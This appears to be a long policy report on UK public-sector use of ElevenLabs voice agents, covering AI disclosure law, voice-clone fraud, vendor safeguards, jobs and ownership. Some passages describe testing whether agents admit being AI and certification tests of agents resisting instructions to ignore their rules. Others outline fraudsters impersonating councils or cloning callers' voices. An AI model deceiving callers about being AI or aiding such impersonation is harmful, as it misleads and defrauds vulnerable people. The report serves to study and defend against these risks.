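The disclosure may need to go beyond "this is an AI". *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a UK experiment from July 2026 in which a chatbot argued for a policy and participants saw different notices. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. A benefits agent isn't meant to persuade anyone, but the result suggests that people can use information about a system's purpose. A council could also tell people that staff may read the transcript.

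### The rules in the EU and the United States

The EU has the clearest general rule. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required providers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. A provider is roughly the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. For the Czech lines, the provider could be ElevenLabs or the Labour Office, depending on what each did.

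Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an AI agent on a phone call should say at the start that it is AI. Calling itself an "assistant" isn't enough, nor is a tone alone. One clear notice is enough in most cases, but reminders are likely to be necessary where callers may be vulnerable or more easily misled, for example in complaints or financial advice. The agent must also say it is AI whenever someone asks. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

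The Act makes an exception when it is obvious that the system is AI. A robotic voice counts towards that, but the European Commission limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" and rules it out for systems open to vulnerable members of the public. A public body in the EU therefore couldn't rely on a distinctive voice alone. The Commission otherwise lets providers decide which measures are suitable.

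Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm CMS. ElevenLabs reported $330 million in yearly revenue at the end of 2025, and 3% of that is about $10 million, so the €15 million limit would apply.

The Act does not generally cover a British council talking to its own residents. But it can apply to a provider based elsewhere if people use its system's output in the EU, unless that use is incidental or unforeseeable. A UK pension line that regularly took calls from retired people in Spain might be covered.

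American rules vary by state. AISI's papers cite California's 2019 bot law as requiring AI to identify itself, but the law bans only bots that mislead people online in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It wouldn't cover a phone call about housing.

Utah requires businesses that use generative AI with consumers to say so when somebody clearly asks, and some licensed professionals must disclose it unasked in high-risk conversations. The need for a clear question is a weakness, because a company could argue that "Are you married?" didn't oblige it to reveal anything. In *RealityTest*, more than two-thirds of responses did not ask directly. Maine instead requires businesses to notify consumers if a chatbot, including one that speaks, could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human.

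Texas has the most relevant rule for public services. Since January 2026, its government agencies have had to tell people, before or at the start of a conversation, that they are dealing with AI, even if it is obvious. The rule should cover Midland's Jacky.

### The rules in the UK and Gov Voice

The UK has no general law that requires an AI to say that it is one. AISI's summary of *RealityTest* cites the EU and California as examples of places where regulation already requires this disclosure. None of the six undertakings in the ElevenLabs memorandum requires it.

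Data protection law also partly addresses this question. It requires an organisation to use personal data fairly and explain who is using it and why. A voice agent that claimed to be human while asking about someone's debts would be hard to defend as fair. But an organisation could probably meet the duty to explain with a privacy notice that didn't tell people they were talking to an AI.

Stronger safeguards apply when a system makes a significant decision about somebody without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell them about the decision, let them challenge it and let them ask for a person to step in. An agent that stopped a payment would be making such a decision, but one that reads out a payment date isn't.

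Consumer law bans companies from misleading customers in ways that affect their choices, so it could apply to a shop whose voice agent pretended to be human. The law would rarely help someone calling about a benefit, because a government department paying benefits isn't usually acting as a trader.

Government guidance goes further than the law. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, published in February 2025, advises officials to clearly identify automated responses to the public. This is a sensible standard for Gov Voice, but a caller couldn't sue a department simply for ignoring it.

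The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which sets the rules for the government's register of algorithmic tools, requires departments to explain why they use a tool, what data it relies on and who is responsible for it. It also covers some arm's-length bodies, but councils are only encouraged to take part. A record is useful to journalists and campaign groups, but not to someone on the phone who doesn't know the register exists.

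DSIT's public description of Gov Voice focuses on the programme's purpose. Buyers normally put details such as the words callers hear in the technical specification or leave them to each organisation. Leaving them to each organisation would be a mistake, because a shared platform makes it possible to settle the question once. The central team could require the same opening announcement on every line and block local instructions that would stop the AI from answering honestly when asked whether it is an AI. If ElevenLabs builds these features for EU customers, including them in Gov Voice should cost very little.

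The government could also use AISI's test to check its own agent. AISI has released the written questions and testing software, and researchers can apply for the recordings. The Gov Voice team could put the direct questions to the agent over a real phone line, then repeat the test whenever ElevenLabs or a council changed the language model. If the agent answered about 300 varied questions without failing, that would be good evidence that it fails less than 1% of the time on questions of that kind. *RealityTest* has few questions from older people and none in Welsh, Punjabi or Polish, so the team would need to collect more from older people and from speakers of those languages.

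## Voice cloning, fraud and ElevenLabs' safeguards

The technology that helps a public body answer its phones can also be used to impersonate its staff and its callers. A voice agent that truthfully says it is an AI can still lie about who it works for. A fraudster could have one ring the tenant with the late Housing Benefit, claim to be the council's AI assistant and ask for her bank details, supposedly to release the money. The fraudster could also ring the council, imitating her voice, and ask it to pay her benefit into a different account.

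Impersonating an official rarely requires voice cloning. Few people know what anyone at their council sounds like, so any fluent voice will do. A clone helps when the target knows the real voice, such as a relative's or a famous politician's, or when a bank uses an automated check to recognise a customer's voice. Safeguards against cloning can therefore do little to stop fraudsters posing as council officials.

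Older voice scams often used a recording, but a voice agent can answer questions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, criminals could use synthetic audio while interacting with a victim, and AI agents could keep large-scale crimes going without human oversight. In the American experiment with 4,100 adults, AI callers already did about as well as human scammers.

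### How much fraud uses a cloned voice

The UK has no official count of voice-clone fraud. The nearest figures come from the City of London Police, the lead force for fraud, and from bank records in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has American figures. City of London Police's *Over 70s targeted as courier fraud exceeds £21 million in 2025* covers an older kind of phone scam, in which callers pose as police or bank staff and send someone to collect cash or cards.

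| What the source counted | Period | Cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK reports in which victims mentioned AI (City of London Police) | 2025–26 | 956 | £9.6 million |
| UK courier fraud (City of London Police) | 2025 | 1,891 | Over £21 million |
| UK telephone banking fraud (UK Finance) | 2025 | 2,904 | £7.9 million |
| American complaints related to AI (FBI) | 2025 | 22,364 | $893 million |
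| American government impersonation (FBI) | 2025 | 32,424 | $798 million |

The two AI totals cover every use of AI, including faked videos and chatbots. Investment fraud made up the largest share of the UK reports, and many of those victims had seen a video in which a public figure seemed to endorse a scheme. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams made up $632 million of the American total. Cloned voices account for only part of the remaining $261 million.

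Both totals also depend on victims knowing that AI was involved. Someone fooled by a perfect clone of her son's voice would report the call as coming from him. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) describes the American figure as "a floor, not a ceiling" for this sort of reason. The totals can also be too high, because people have become worse at recognising real voices and some will blame AI for a call from a human. The British count rose nearly fivefold in a year, from 193 reports, and publicity about AI probably explains some of the rise.

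UK Finance sorts scams in which victims approve the payment themselves into eight types, none specific to AI. Widespread voice cloning should still push up certain kinds of fraud in its figures, but that had not happened by 2025. Losses to people posing as bank staff or police fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since comparable records began in 2020, and losses from telephone banking fraud fell by more than half. Better checks by banks may have hidden a rise in attempts, and fewer people now bank by phone. Even so, the figures show little sign of a large rise in successful voice-clone fraud.

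Fraudsters still succeed with older methods. Victims lost more than twice as much to courier fraud as to all the AI fraud reported to police. EC1 Echo quotes Oliver Little of the City of London Police, who told London Assembly members that criminals could turn "Hi Mum" text messages into a realistic voice, but that plenty of basic frauds remained effective. A council should prepare for more convincing calls without assuming that most fraudsters use AI.

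### Misuse of ElevenLabs' tools

In January 2023, people on the message board 4chan used ElevenLabs' software to make celebrities appear to say racist, sexist and violent things, according to the OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Tool Misused for Deepfake Hate Speech and Fraud* (2023). The company was still testing the product with the public. It responded within days by ending custom voices for free users, announcing a tool to detect AI-generated audio and banning accounts that people reported for harmful content, as Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023) describes.

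A year later, voters in New Hampshire received an automated call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's presidential primary. The attorney general's office described the call as an apparent attempt to disrupt the election. Fortune (2024) reported that ElevenLabs had banned the account responsible.

The 2023 measures did not prevent the call. Users already had to pay by credit card to clone a voice, and the detection tool had been available since June 2023. A payment record can help identify a user afterwards, but Fortune could not establish whether ElevenLabs had given one to the investigators.

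ElevenLabs set out tighter rules for that year's elections. It treated robocalls, chatbots and impersonation in political campaigning as "a direct violation of our terms" and was developing new ways to find abuse. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* also backed an American bill against deceptive AI in campaign adverts. By February 2026, when the company announced its research partnership with AISI, it listed political as well as celebrity voices among those it blocked from being cloned.

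### What each safeguard can stop

ElevenLabs describes its safeguards as layers, so that one may catch what another misses. In *Safety*, the company accepts that the safeguards will sometimes fail to stop a malicious user or will block an honest one.

Blocking famous voices deals with the most public kind of abuse, such as a fake speech by a prime minister, but it protects only people whose voices the company has decided to block. Those people don't include the tenant, her mother or the head of her council's housing department.

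Verification before cloning could protect ordinary people because it aims to establish that the person in the recordings has agreed. When ElevenLabs announced the AISI partnership, it described verification as a requirement for voice cloning in general, but its safety page mentions a required technological check only for its Professional Voice Cloning tool. This matters because Barrington's and Lavan's teams made their convincing clones with the instant version. A strict check would also need an exception for people who can no longer speak, since they can't record a new sample to prove that an old one is theirs.

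An older version of ElevenLabs' safety page says that the company can trace audio to the account that made it, and that users must provide billing details before cloning a voice. These measures should deter people who use their own names. Tracing also gives police somewhere to start after the harm is done, although an account doesn't always lead to the person behind it, who may live abroad.

Moderation can catch misuse earlier. ElevenLabs uses software and human reviewers to look for banned content, takes reports from the public and refers crimes to the police. Hate speech and threats are relatively easy to recognise from the words alone. Fraud is harder to recognise because a criminal or a real council's voice agent could say "your payment is delayed, so I need to confirm your details", and a reviewer would need to know who was speaking and why to tell them apart.

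The audio classifier estimates whether ElevenLabs' software made a clip. Journalists and investigators can use it on a suspicious recording, as Bloomberg did with the Biden call, but by then people have already heard it. A negative result doesn't mean the voice is human, because another company's software may have produced it. ElevenLabs also uses C2PA, an industry standard for attaching information about origin to a media file. That information is useful online but doesn't reach somebody who hears the audio over an ordinary phone line.

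Detection during a call would be more useful to her. ElevenLabs supports organisations working on this, and Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports a partnership with one of them, Reality Defender.

### Who has checked the safeguards

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with six companies' tools. According to IT Brew (2025), ElevenLabs was one of four companies that only required the tester to confirm the right to clone the voice by ticking a box or making a similar declaration. The other two had somewhat better safeguards, but those were not reliable either.

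Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* called for a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent and suggested that products with minimal safeguards might break existing consumer law. Its test is now 21 months old, and ElevenLabs may have tightened its process since. The company could settle this by publishing how it verifies consent for instant clones and letting outsiders repeat the test.

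The 2026 ElevenLabs case study hosted by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards body, is best read as the company's description of itself, which makes it much weaker evidence than its place on a NIST website suggests. NIST invites companies to submit examples of how they use its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and NIST's *Use Cases* states that it does not "validate or endorse" any organisation or its approach. Every link in the case study leads to ElevenLabs' own pages, and the contact address belongs to the company's safety team.

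AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, did involve outside testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the standard in 2025. ElevenLabs announced its certification in February 2026 after 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk, including false answers, data leaks and attempts to make an agent ignore its instructions. AIUC runs these simulated attacks itself, and an auditor then reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. The announcement doesn't name the auditor, but Schellman is the most likely candidate because it had become the first firm authorised to do these audits only eight days earlier (Schellman, 2026).

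ElevenLabs published the number of tests but not how many its agents failed. If AIUC divided the tests evenly, each category had about 417. Even if the agents failed none of the tests in a category, their true failure rate for that kind of attack could be as high as about 0.7%.

AIUC also has a financial interest in the result. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC wrote the standard, runs the tests and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this to credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which earned their fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. That is a real incentive, but its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. ElevenLabs helps write the standard's requirements for voice.

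The vendor also decides which agent to put forward for certification. A council's agent on Gov Voice would have its own instructions and access to payment records, so ElevenLabs' certificate would not automatically cover it. The company says its customers start with up to 75% of the requirements met. The government could ask for Gov Voice to meet the rest, and for the results of the latest quarterly retest, since the certificate lasts only 12 months.

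The insurance covers losses from mistakes such as an agent giving a customer wrong information. ElevenLabs calls it the first policy of its kind for voice agents. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* attributes that claim to the company without confirming it. The announcement does not state any payout limits or exclusions. The insurance would compensate an organisation after an error, but the tenant would still need her rent money in the meantime.

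AIUC-1's biggest limitation as a safeguard against fraud is that it mainly tests whether an agent behaves properly when attacked. Consumer Reports tested whether a stranger could clone a person's voice. An agent could pass every AIUC-1 test while ElevenLabs' cloning tool remained easy to misuse.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, also lists ElevenLabs in its public register. The entries are self-assessments, in which ElevenLabs supplies its own answers, and the company renewed one of them in September 2026. They are a reasonable source of questions for a buyer to ask.

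### Checking callers without relying on their voices

Some banks identify phone customers by comparing their speech with a stored voiceprint. UK Finance still considers this effective against telephone banking fraud, but the City of London Police have reports from victims who believe that criminals used cloned voices to get past phone banking security. Victims seldom know exactly how a fraudster got into their account, so these reports don't prove that the technology has failed. But people can't change their voices after somebody has copied them, and a public body setting up a new identity check has little reason to depend on voiceprints.

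Another reason for caution is that HMRC, the tax authority, had to delete about 5 million voiceprints in 2019 because it had not obtained proper consent for them.

Software that detects artificial speech wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose a council gets 1,000 calls a day, one of them from a cloned voice, and its detector is right 99% of the time about both human and artificial voices. It would probably catch the clone, but it would also flag about ten genuine callers. Rejecting every artificial voice would also shut out people with motor neurone disease who speak through the clones that ElevenLabs gives away.

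The council should instead match the check to the harm that a false caller could do.

| Request | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| How often does the council pay Housing Benefit? | None |
| Has my payment gone out? | A reference number typed on the keypad, plus another detail |
| Send my money to a new account | Approval in the tenant's online account, or a call back to a number already on file |

One-time codes sent by text are convenient but not enough on their own for a change of bank account. UK Finance reports that criminals regularly persuade people to reveal them. If the council uses a code, the message should state what it authorises, for example "this code will change where we pay your benefit". The council can also warn the tenant through their old contact details and wait a few days before paying into the new account. Staff would need a way to shorten the wait for somebody who has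 fled an abusive partner and can no longer use the old account safely.

As in the energy company test, these rules belong in the software that controls the records, where a caller can't bypass them by manipulating the language model. Staff need equally strict rules, or fraudsters will ask to speak to a person instead. People without a smartphone or an online account should be able to prove who they are in person or by post.

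### Letting people check that a call is really from the government

A person who receives a call has less information than the organisation making it. She can't see the caller's records, and fraudsters can falsify the number on her screen. A familiar Gov Voice accent would not help either, because once people associated a voice with the government, fraudsters would have a reason to copy it. ElevenLabs could add the voice to its blocked list, but other companies' software could still imitate it.

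The safest check is to end the call and ring a number from a trusted source. Which? advises using the one on a bank card or statement, and bank customers can also dial 159 to reach their bank. Public bodies could likewise offer one short, well-publicised number that connects people to the council or department that supposedly rang them. The shared Gov Voice platform would be a natural place to run it. Whoever answered would need to see a record of outgoing calls to tell the tenant whether the council had really tried to reach her.

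A genuine agent could make this easy by giving its reason for calling in general terms, leaving a reference number and inviting her to ring back through the number on the council's website. It should never ask for bank details, a passcode or a payment on a call it started. The rule has to be the same across government, because people won't remember which departments make exceptions.

DSIT described Gov Voice as a way to handle enquiries, so the government could go further and promise that its voice agents will only answer calls. This would rule out useful calls such as appointment reminders, though most of these could go by text or letter. People could then follow a rule of hanging up on any AI that rings and says it is from the council, without having to judge anybody's voice.

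## Jobs, investment and who owns ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs plans to double its UK workforce to 200 in 2026 and triple the size of its London headquarters. The memorandum probably had little effect on these plans, because the company had been growing faster in Britain before it signed.

### How much of the growth was already planned

ElevenLabs opened its London office in 2024 with just over 20 people and already expected the number to pass 100. Its UK workforce grew from 18 to 68 in the year to September 2025, according to *ElevenLabs scales UK and US presence* (Sklar, 2025). At that rate, it would have passed 200 in about July 2026. Growth that fast seldom lasts, but doubling the workforce in a year would still be slower than the company's recent growth.

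The bigger headquarters also fits a wider pattern of AI companies taking more office space in London. They took more than 700,000 square feet in the first half of 2026, over twice as much as in the whole of 2025 (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms double London office space as tech boom fuels property demand*).

ElevenLabs made similar promises elsewhere. Nichols (2026) reported that it planned to open a Toronto office and to double its Canadian workforce by the end of 2026. Hoodline (2026) reported a plan for 230 new jobs in New York, and ElevenLabs announced 173 in California. Dina reported that the company would more than triple its staff in Warsaw.

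| Place | Plan | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| UK | From about 100 staff to 200 in 2026 | None under the memorandum |
| New York | 230 new jobs and $33 million of investment | Up to $4.4 million in tax credits |
| California | 173 new jobs | A state tax credit |
| Warsaw | From 60 staff to more than 200 | $11 million, in return for shares |

Area Development's *ElevenLabs Expands New York City Operations* (2026) explains that New York's tax credits depend on performance. The state would pay up to about $19,000 per job, but it can keep the money if the jobs don't appear. The UK government is paying nothing for the London jobs. That is a better deal if the jobs would have come anyway, but it leaves the government with nothing to withhold if they don't come.

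By early December 2026 ElevenLabs had not announced reaching 200 UK staff or moving into the new headquarters. In September ElevenLabs (2026) put its worldwide workforce at 800 but gave no figures by country. If it meets the target, roughly a quarter of its staff will be in the UK.

The UK company's accounts for 2026 will provide a check on staff numbers, but they are not due until September 2027. They will give the average number of employees over the year, so if the workforce grew steadily from 100 to 200, they would show about 150.

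### Training and reskilling

ElevenLabs and the government had announced no joint training or reskilling scheme by early December. The memorandum doesn't specify a college, a group of workers or a number of training places, so it gave officials little to start from. Under Synthesia's more specific agreement, the company would explore using its video software to spread training material from the government's AI Skills Hub.

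ElevenLabs began supporting some British academics before the memorandum. It gives them free access to its software and help with research, and its partners include Carolyn McGettigan, a voice scientist at University College London. This support could help to train specialists in voice AI. Attracting specialists from abroad also depends on visas, which are the Home Office's responsibility, not DSIT's.

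### What automated calls could mean for contact-centre staff

People who answer phones are the most likely to need retraining because of ElevenLabs' products. Gov Voice is unlikely to have caused any of them to lose their jobs by December 2026, but if it works, public bodies will need fewer people to handle simple calls.

The number of staff needed would probably fall by less than the number of calls they handle. Suppose a council gets 1,000 calls a day, lasting six minutes on average. That is 100 hours of work, or about 17 people who each spend six hours on the phone. If a voice agent resolves the easier half of the calls, which average four minutes, the other 500 will average eight minutes. The council will still need about 11 people, roughly a third fewer than before.

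The council could then cut six jobs, or keep all 17 people and answer the remaining calls much faster. Either way, staff would spend the whole day on debts, disputes and distressed callers, with no quick questions about opening hours in between. They may need longer breaks and more training, which would use up some of the savings.

If an adviser costs £35,000 a year including pension and overheads, Gov Voice would have to save the time of about 86 advisers across the public sector to cover its £3 million a year before tax. DWP alone has far more advisers than that. This rough estimate leaves out what each organisation spends on connecting its phone lines and checking the agent's answers.

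British unions want a say in how employers use AI in public services, but they do not generally oppose its use. The Trades Union Congress, the federation most of them belong to, published a draft law in 2024 that would require employers to consult unions before introducing high-risk AI at work. PCS, the largest civil service union, has members in DWP and HMRC contact centres and argues that AI should support staff, not replace them.

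Starmer's government was keener on savings. In March 2025 Starmer told civil servants that nobody should spend substantial time on a task that AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. His government also planned to cut departments' running costs. Burnham's ministers have put more emphasis on studying AI's effects. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) describes a new AI Economics Institute that will give policymakers evidence on AI's opportunities and challenges.

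Neither government promised to protect contact-centre jobs. The press release announcing the memorandum presented trade unions as partners, but the memorandum does not mention them. An employer that plans 20 or more redundancies at one site within 90 days must consult the recognised union, but it can avoid redundancies by not replacing people who leave. Contact centres tend to lose staff quickly, so the main effect of voice agents could be fewer vacancies.

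DSIT could have used the memorandum's reskilling clause to help these workers. Voice agents create some work that experienced advisers would do well, such as checking samples of calls, correcting out-of-date guidance and deciding which callers should go straight to a person. Even if a scheme had trained only 50 advisers for this work, outsiders could have checked how many places it provided.

### British, American or Polish

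The memorandum fairly describes ElevenLabs as "founded in the UK". Companies House's *Company Overview for ELEVEN LABS LTD (13826669)* gives the date of incorporation as 4 January 2022. Both founders went to British universities and started their careers in London.

But Eleven Labs Ltd is only a small part of the business. It had net assets of about £301,000 at the end of 2024, according to Endole's *Eleven Labs Ltd*, a summary of its filings. Investors valued the whole group at about $3.3 billion at around the same time. The UK company has only one shareholder, so the investment funds must hold their shares in a company above it, almost certainly the American corporation Eleven Labs Inc.

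The filings list Staniszewski and Dabkowski as people with significant control over the UK company. This usually means holding more than 25% of the shares or votes, directly or through another company, but it can also mean other forms of control, so the listing doesn't prove that each owns a quarter of the group. Staniszewski is a British and Polish national who lives in England, and Dabkowski is a Polish national who lives in Poland.

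ElevenLabs is an American-registered group with Polish founders, a chief executive in England and its European headquarters in London, so several countries can claim it. Ingham calls it British, and The Next Web's *Poland bought a stake in ElevenLabs to grow its next AI champion* calls it "Polish by origin, not by address".

Which national label fits ElevenLabs depends on why someone is asking. For jobs, it matters where people work. Legal control over data depends on which company holds the data and which courts can give that company orders. Profits can go to other countries, because shareholders live all over the world.

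### The Polish stake and the new valuation

On 17 June 2026, nine days after the UK published its memorandum, Poland's state development bank, BGK, announced that it had bought 42 million zloty (about $11 million) of shares in ElevenLabs through its investment arm, Vinci. Notes from Poland (2026) reported that BGK did not disclose the size of its stake, but at the February valuation of $11 billion, $11 million would buy about 0.1% of the company.

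A stake that small gives Poland almost no influence over the company. BGK's main aim was to support AI Lab Poland, a national programme for AI start-ups that it launched the same day. Still, Poland can sell its shares, which would have roughly doubled in value by the end of September.

That month investors bought $300 million of shares from ElevenLabs' employees at a price that valued the company at $22 billion. ElevenLabs (2026) named two American firms, Wellington and T. Rowe Price, as the lead investors. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and a Canadian teachers' pension plan invested for the first time.

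The sale raised no new money for ElevenLabs, but it let staff, including those in London, turn shares into cash. The $22 billion valuation is based on what a few investors paid for about 1.4% of the company, and a buyer of the whole business might pay a different price. ElevenLabs attributes much of its growth to voice agents, which by then handled more than 15 million conversations a week, three times as many as in February.

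ElevenLabs' ownership may soon change again. *EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund in talks to invest in ElevenLabs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company was seeking more than $500 million and that the €5 billion fund was in talks to invest. The Information's *ElevenLabs Hires CFO, Eyes 2028 IPO* reported that the company might list on a stock exchange in 2028. A listing would require it to publish much more about its owners, staff and where it makes its money.

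### Whether it matters that the supplier is American

Critics of Britain's reliance on American technology companies worry about who could cut off a service or access its data. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American authorities with a valid legal order can require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if it is stored in Britain. The US government could also restrict what American companies sell abroad. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after the US imposed sanctions on him, although Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the court.

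ElevenLabs could raise its prices or drop a product after dozens of public bodies have come to depend on it. That is a more ordinary risk than a sudden cut-off of British council phone lines, which is very unlikely. A British supplier could also raise its prices or drop a product, but the government would have more ways to put pressure on a company whose owners and main business were in the UK.

Public contracts can help a young company grow, because other buyers treat a government customer as a sign of quality. If the company is foreign-owned, Britain gets the service and some jobs, but much of the increase in the company's value goes to shareholders abroad.

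Defenders of buying from ElevenLabs can reply that callers need an agent that understands them, wherever its parent company is registered. A worse British product would fail on more calls, and a more expensive one would leave less money for staff. ElevenLabs also employs engineers in London, whereas a company registered in Britain could do most of its work abroad.

Procurement law supports this view. The UK and the US both belong to an international agreement on public purchasing, so a British department normally can't reject an American bidder for being American. DSIT could have set strict rules on security and data storage for Gov Voice, but it couldn't simply have reserved the contract for a British company.

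Replacing ElevenLabs with a British company might not end the dependence either. A voice agent also needs a language model and computers to run it on, and American companies supply many of both. The ElevenLabs agent in the energy company test used an OpenAI model. A British agent that used the same model and ran in an American company's data centre would leave the government exposed to most of the same risks.

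The critics are right that dependence is a problem, but the supplier's nationality is a poor measure of it. A more useful measure would be how quickly the government could replace each part of the system. In a cascade, one company can supply the speech recognition and another the voice, if the contract allows it and the parts use common standards. Outsiders can't judge how well Gov Voice would handle such a change because its exit schedule is still redacted.

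### Buying from British AI companies

The government has a separate scheme for buying from British companies, which is part of Sovereign AI, a programme to support the country's AI industry. The scheme makes the government an early customer for start-ups and other small and medium-sized firms. Each firm develops a product for a particular public need, tests it in real conditions and keeps the intellectual property. Some can get part of the money upfront, which helps those without large cash reserves.

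These are research and development contracts, which are largely exempt from the usual procurement rules. That probably explains how the government can favour British companies here when it couldn't for Gov Voice.

HM Treasury launched the scheme on 31 August with £100 million and four competitions, none of them about phone services. They covered NHS productivity, efficient computing, AI for defence and the security of AI agents. By 2 December the budget had grown to £180 million and the Cabinet Office had announced the first two awards: £3.1 million for Arondite, a defence technology company, and £2 million for Doubleword, which works on running AI models more cheaply. The awards total £5.1 million, less than 3% of the budget and a little over half the value of Gov Voice before tax.

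Both projects deal with dependence more directly than a British voice agent would. Arondite's contract is meant to let the armed forces change AI models without replacing the systems underneath. Over 18 months, Doubleword will give the government access to open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on computers in the UK. If that works, a public body could use such a model in a voice agent and buy only the voice from ElevenLabs.

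Britain also has voice companies that could compete for this kind of work. PolyAI, which grew out of the University of Cambridge, makes voice agents for customers such as the hotel group Marriott. *Who Really Owns the UK’s Booming Voice AI Industry?* (Banerjee, 2026) gives its reported valuation as $750 million. The finance chief of Speechmatics told a UK parliamentary committee that the company, founded in Cambridge in 2006, specialises in speech recognition and has since launched a conversational product.

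These companies are some evidence for the memorandum's claim that the UK is "already a global leader" in voice and audio AI. But the investment figures behind such claims depend heavily on ElevenLabs. Banerjee reports that the company has raised more than £600 million, about a fifth of all the money that UK voice and computer vision companies have ever raised. Counting ElevenLabs as American would remove that money from the UK total.

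Foreign companies have also bought British voice technology companies. Amazon bought the Cambridge company Evi in 2012 and used its technology in Alexa. Apple bought another, VocalIQ, to improve Siri, and in 2022 Spotify paid €93 million for Sonantic, a London company that made synthetic voices. PolyAI is still independent, but in 2024 it said American companies provided 70% of its revenue. A department that chose a British supplier partly for its nationality would need the right to end the contract if a foreign company bought the supplier.

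## The UK's other memoranda with AI companies and what they produced

ElevenLabs is one of at least seven AI companies that have signed a memorandum with the UK government since February 2025. Four of the other six are American. Only the memorandum with Anthropic has clearly led to a new project for the public, an online assistant for job seekers that Anthropic agreed to help build for free.

### Counting the memorandums

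ElevenLabs' memorandum is the UK government's sixth or seventh with an AI company. The Next Web counted it as the fifth, after those with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Nvidia, but missed Cohere and Synthesia. DSIT published the UK's agreement with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, in June 2025 as *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025). Synthesia's memorandum appeared on the same day as ElevenLabs'.

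The Next Web counted five "frontier" AI companies, meaning those that develop the most advanced models, but its list doesn't fit that description well. It includes Nvidia, which is best known for its chips, and omits Cohere, which builds its own language models. Replacing Nvidia with Cohere would still give a total of five.

The total is nine if it includes research agreements with AISI. ElevenLabs also called its February partnership a memorandum, and AISI signed one with Google DeepMind in December 2025, alongside DSIT's broader agreement with the company.

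| Company | Date | Subjects | Legally binding? | Known results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 February 2025 | Online public services, security research, science | No | Won an unpaid pilot to build a GOV.UK assistant |
| Nvidia | 9 June 2025 | University research on AI in telecoms | No | No clear public result |
| Cohere | 16 June 2025 | Civil service tools, fellowships, security, defence | No | No clear public result |
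| OpenAI | 21 July 2025 | Use of AI in government and business, infrastructure, security | No | No DSIT trials by March 2026; data storage in the UK and plans for data centres |
| Google DeepMind | 11 December 2025 | Public services, science, security | No | Research agreement with AISI; laboratory planned for 2026 |
| Synthesia | 8 June 2026 | AI skills and training videos | No | No clear public result |
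| ElevenLabs | 8 June 2026 | Accessible online services, security research, skills | No | Security research continuing; Gov Voice won in a separate competition |

### Anthropic and the GOV.UK assistant

Anthropic and DSIT agreed to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online, and to continue the company's research with AISI. The UK government's text also lists possible work on science, start-ups and the AI supply chain.

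Less than six weeks after the signing, DSIT invited AI companies to a webinar about a GOV.UK assistant that could carry out tasks as well as answer questions. DSIT's *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025) said the department had already used "two-way partnerships with AI vendors" to learn what such systems could do, and now wanted to hear from companies with their own large language models. It said the first stage would not suit consultancies and firms that install other companies' AI unless they joined another bidder.

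The competition ran from 18 August to 12 September 2025. DSIT's tender notice, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), put the contract's value at £0. The winner would work unpaid on a 12-month pilot with a "clear pathway to production deployment", according to the trade association techUK's guide for its members, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025). Other suppliers could probably compete later for paid work on security, data and testing.

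*Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK* (Tarre, 2026) reported on 28 January that Anthropic had won the work, almost four months after DSIT had planned to start. The assistant runs on Anthropic's Claude model and is meant to give people careers advice, help them find training and direct them to the right services. It should also remember earlier conversations, although users can control what it keeps. Anthropic's engineers are working with the Government Digital Service so that civil servants can eventually maintain the system.

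Anthropic called the assistant "one of the first major outcomes" of its work under the memorandum. That is reasonable, since both cover the same subject and DSIT had spent the intervening months learning from AI companies. But Anthropic still had to win a competition, and the tender specified a service, a group of users and an end date, which the memorandum did not.

It isn't clear whether any jobseekers were using the assistant by early December 2026. Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* reported in January that the government expected the pilot to begin later in the year. The tender notice set an end date of 1 October 2026, with a possible extension to 1 April 2027. Twelve months from Anthropic's selection would end in late January 2027, so the delay alone could have used up most of the extension. DSIT had originally hoped to offer the assistant to everyone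 during 2026–27.

DIGIT quotes a promise to move to each new stage of the plan only if the technology was safe and reliable. If it worked for jobseekers, the government would try it on other tasks, such as registering with a new doctor after moving house.

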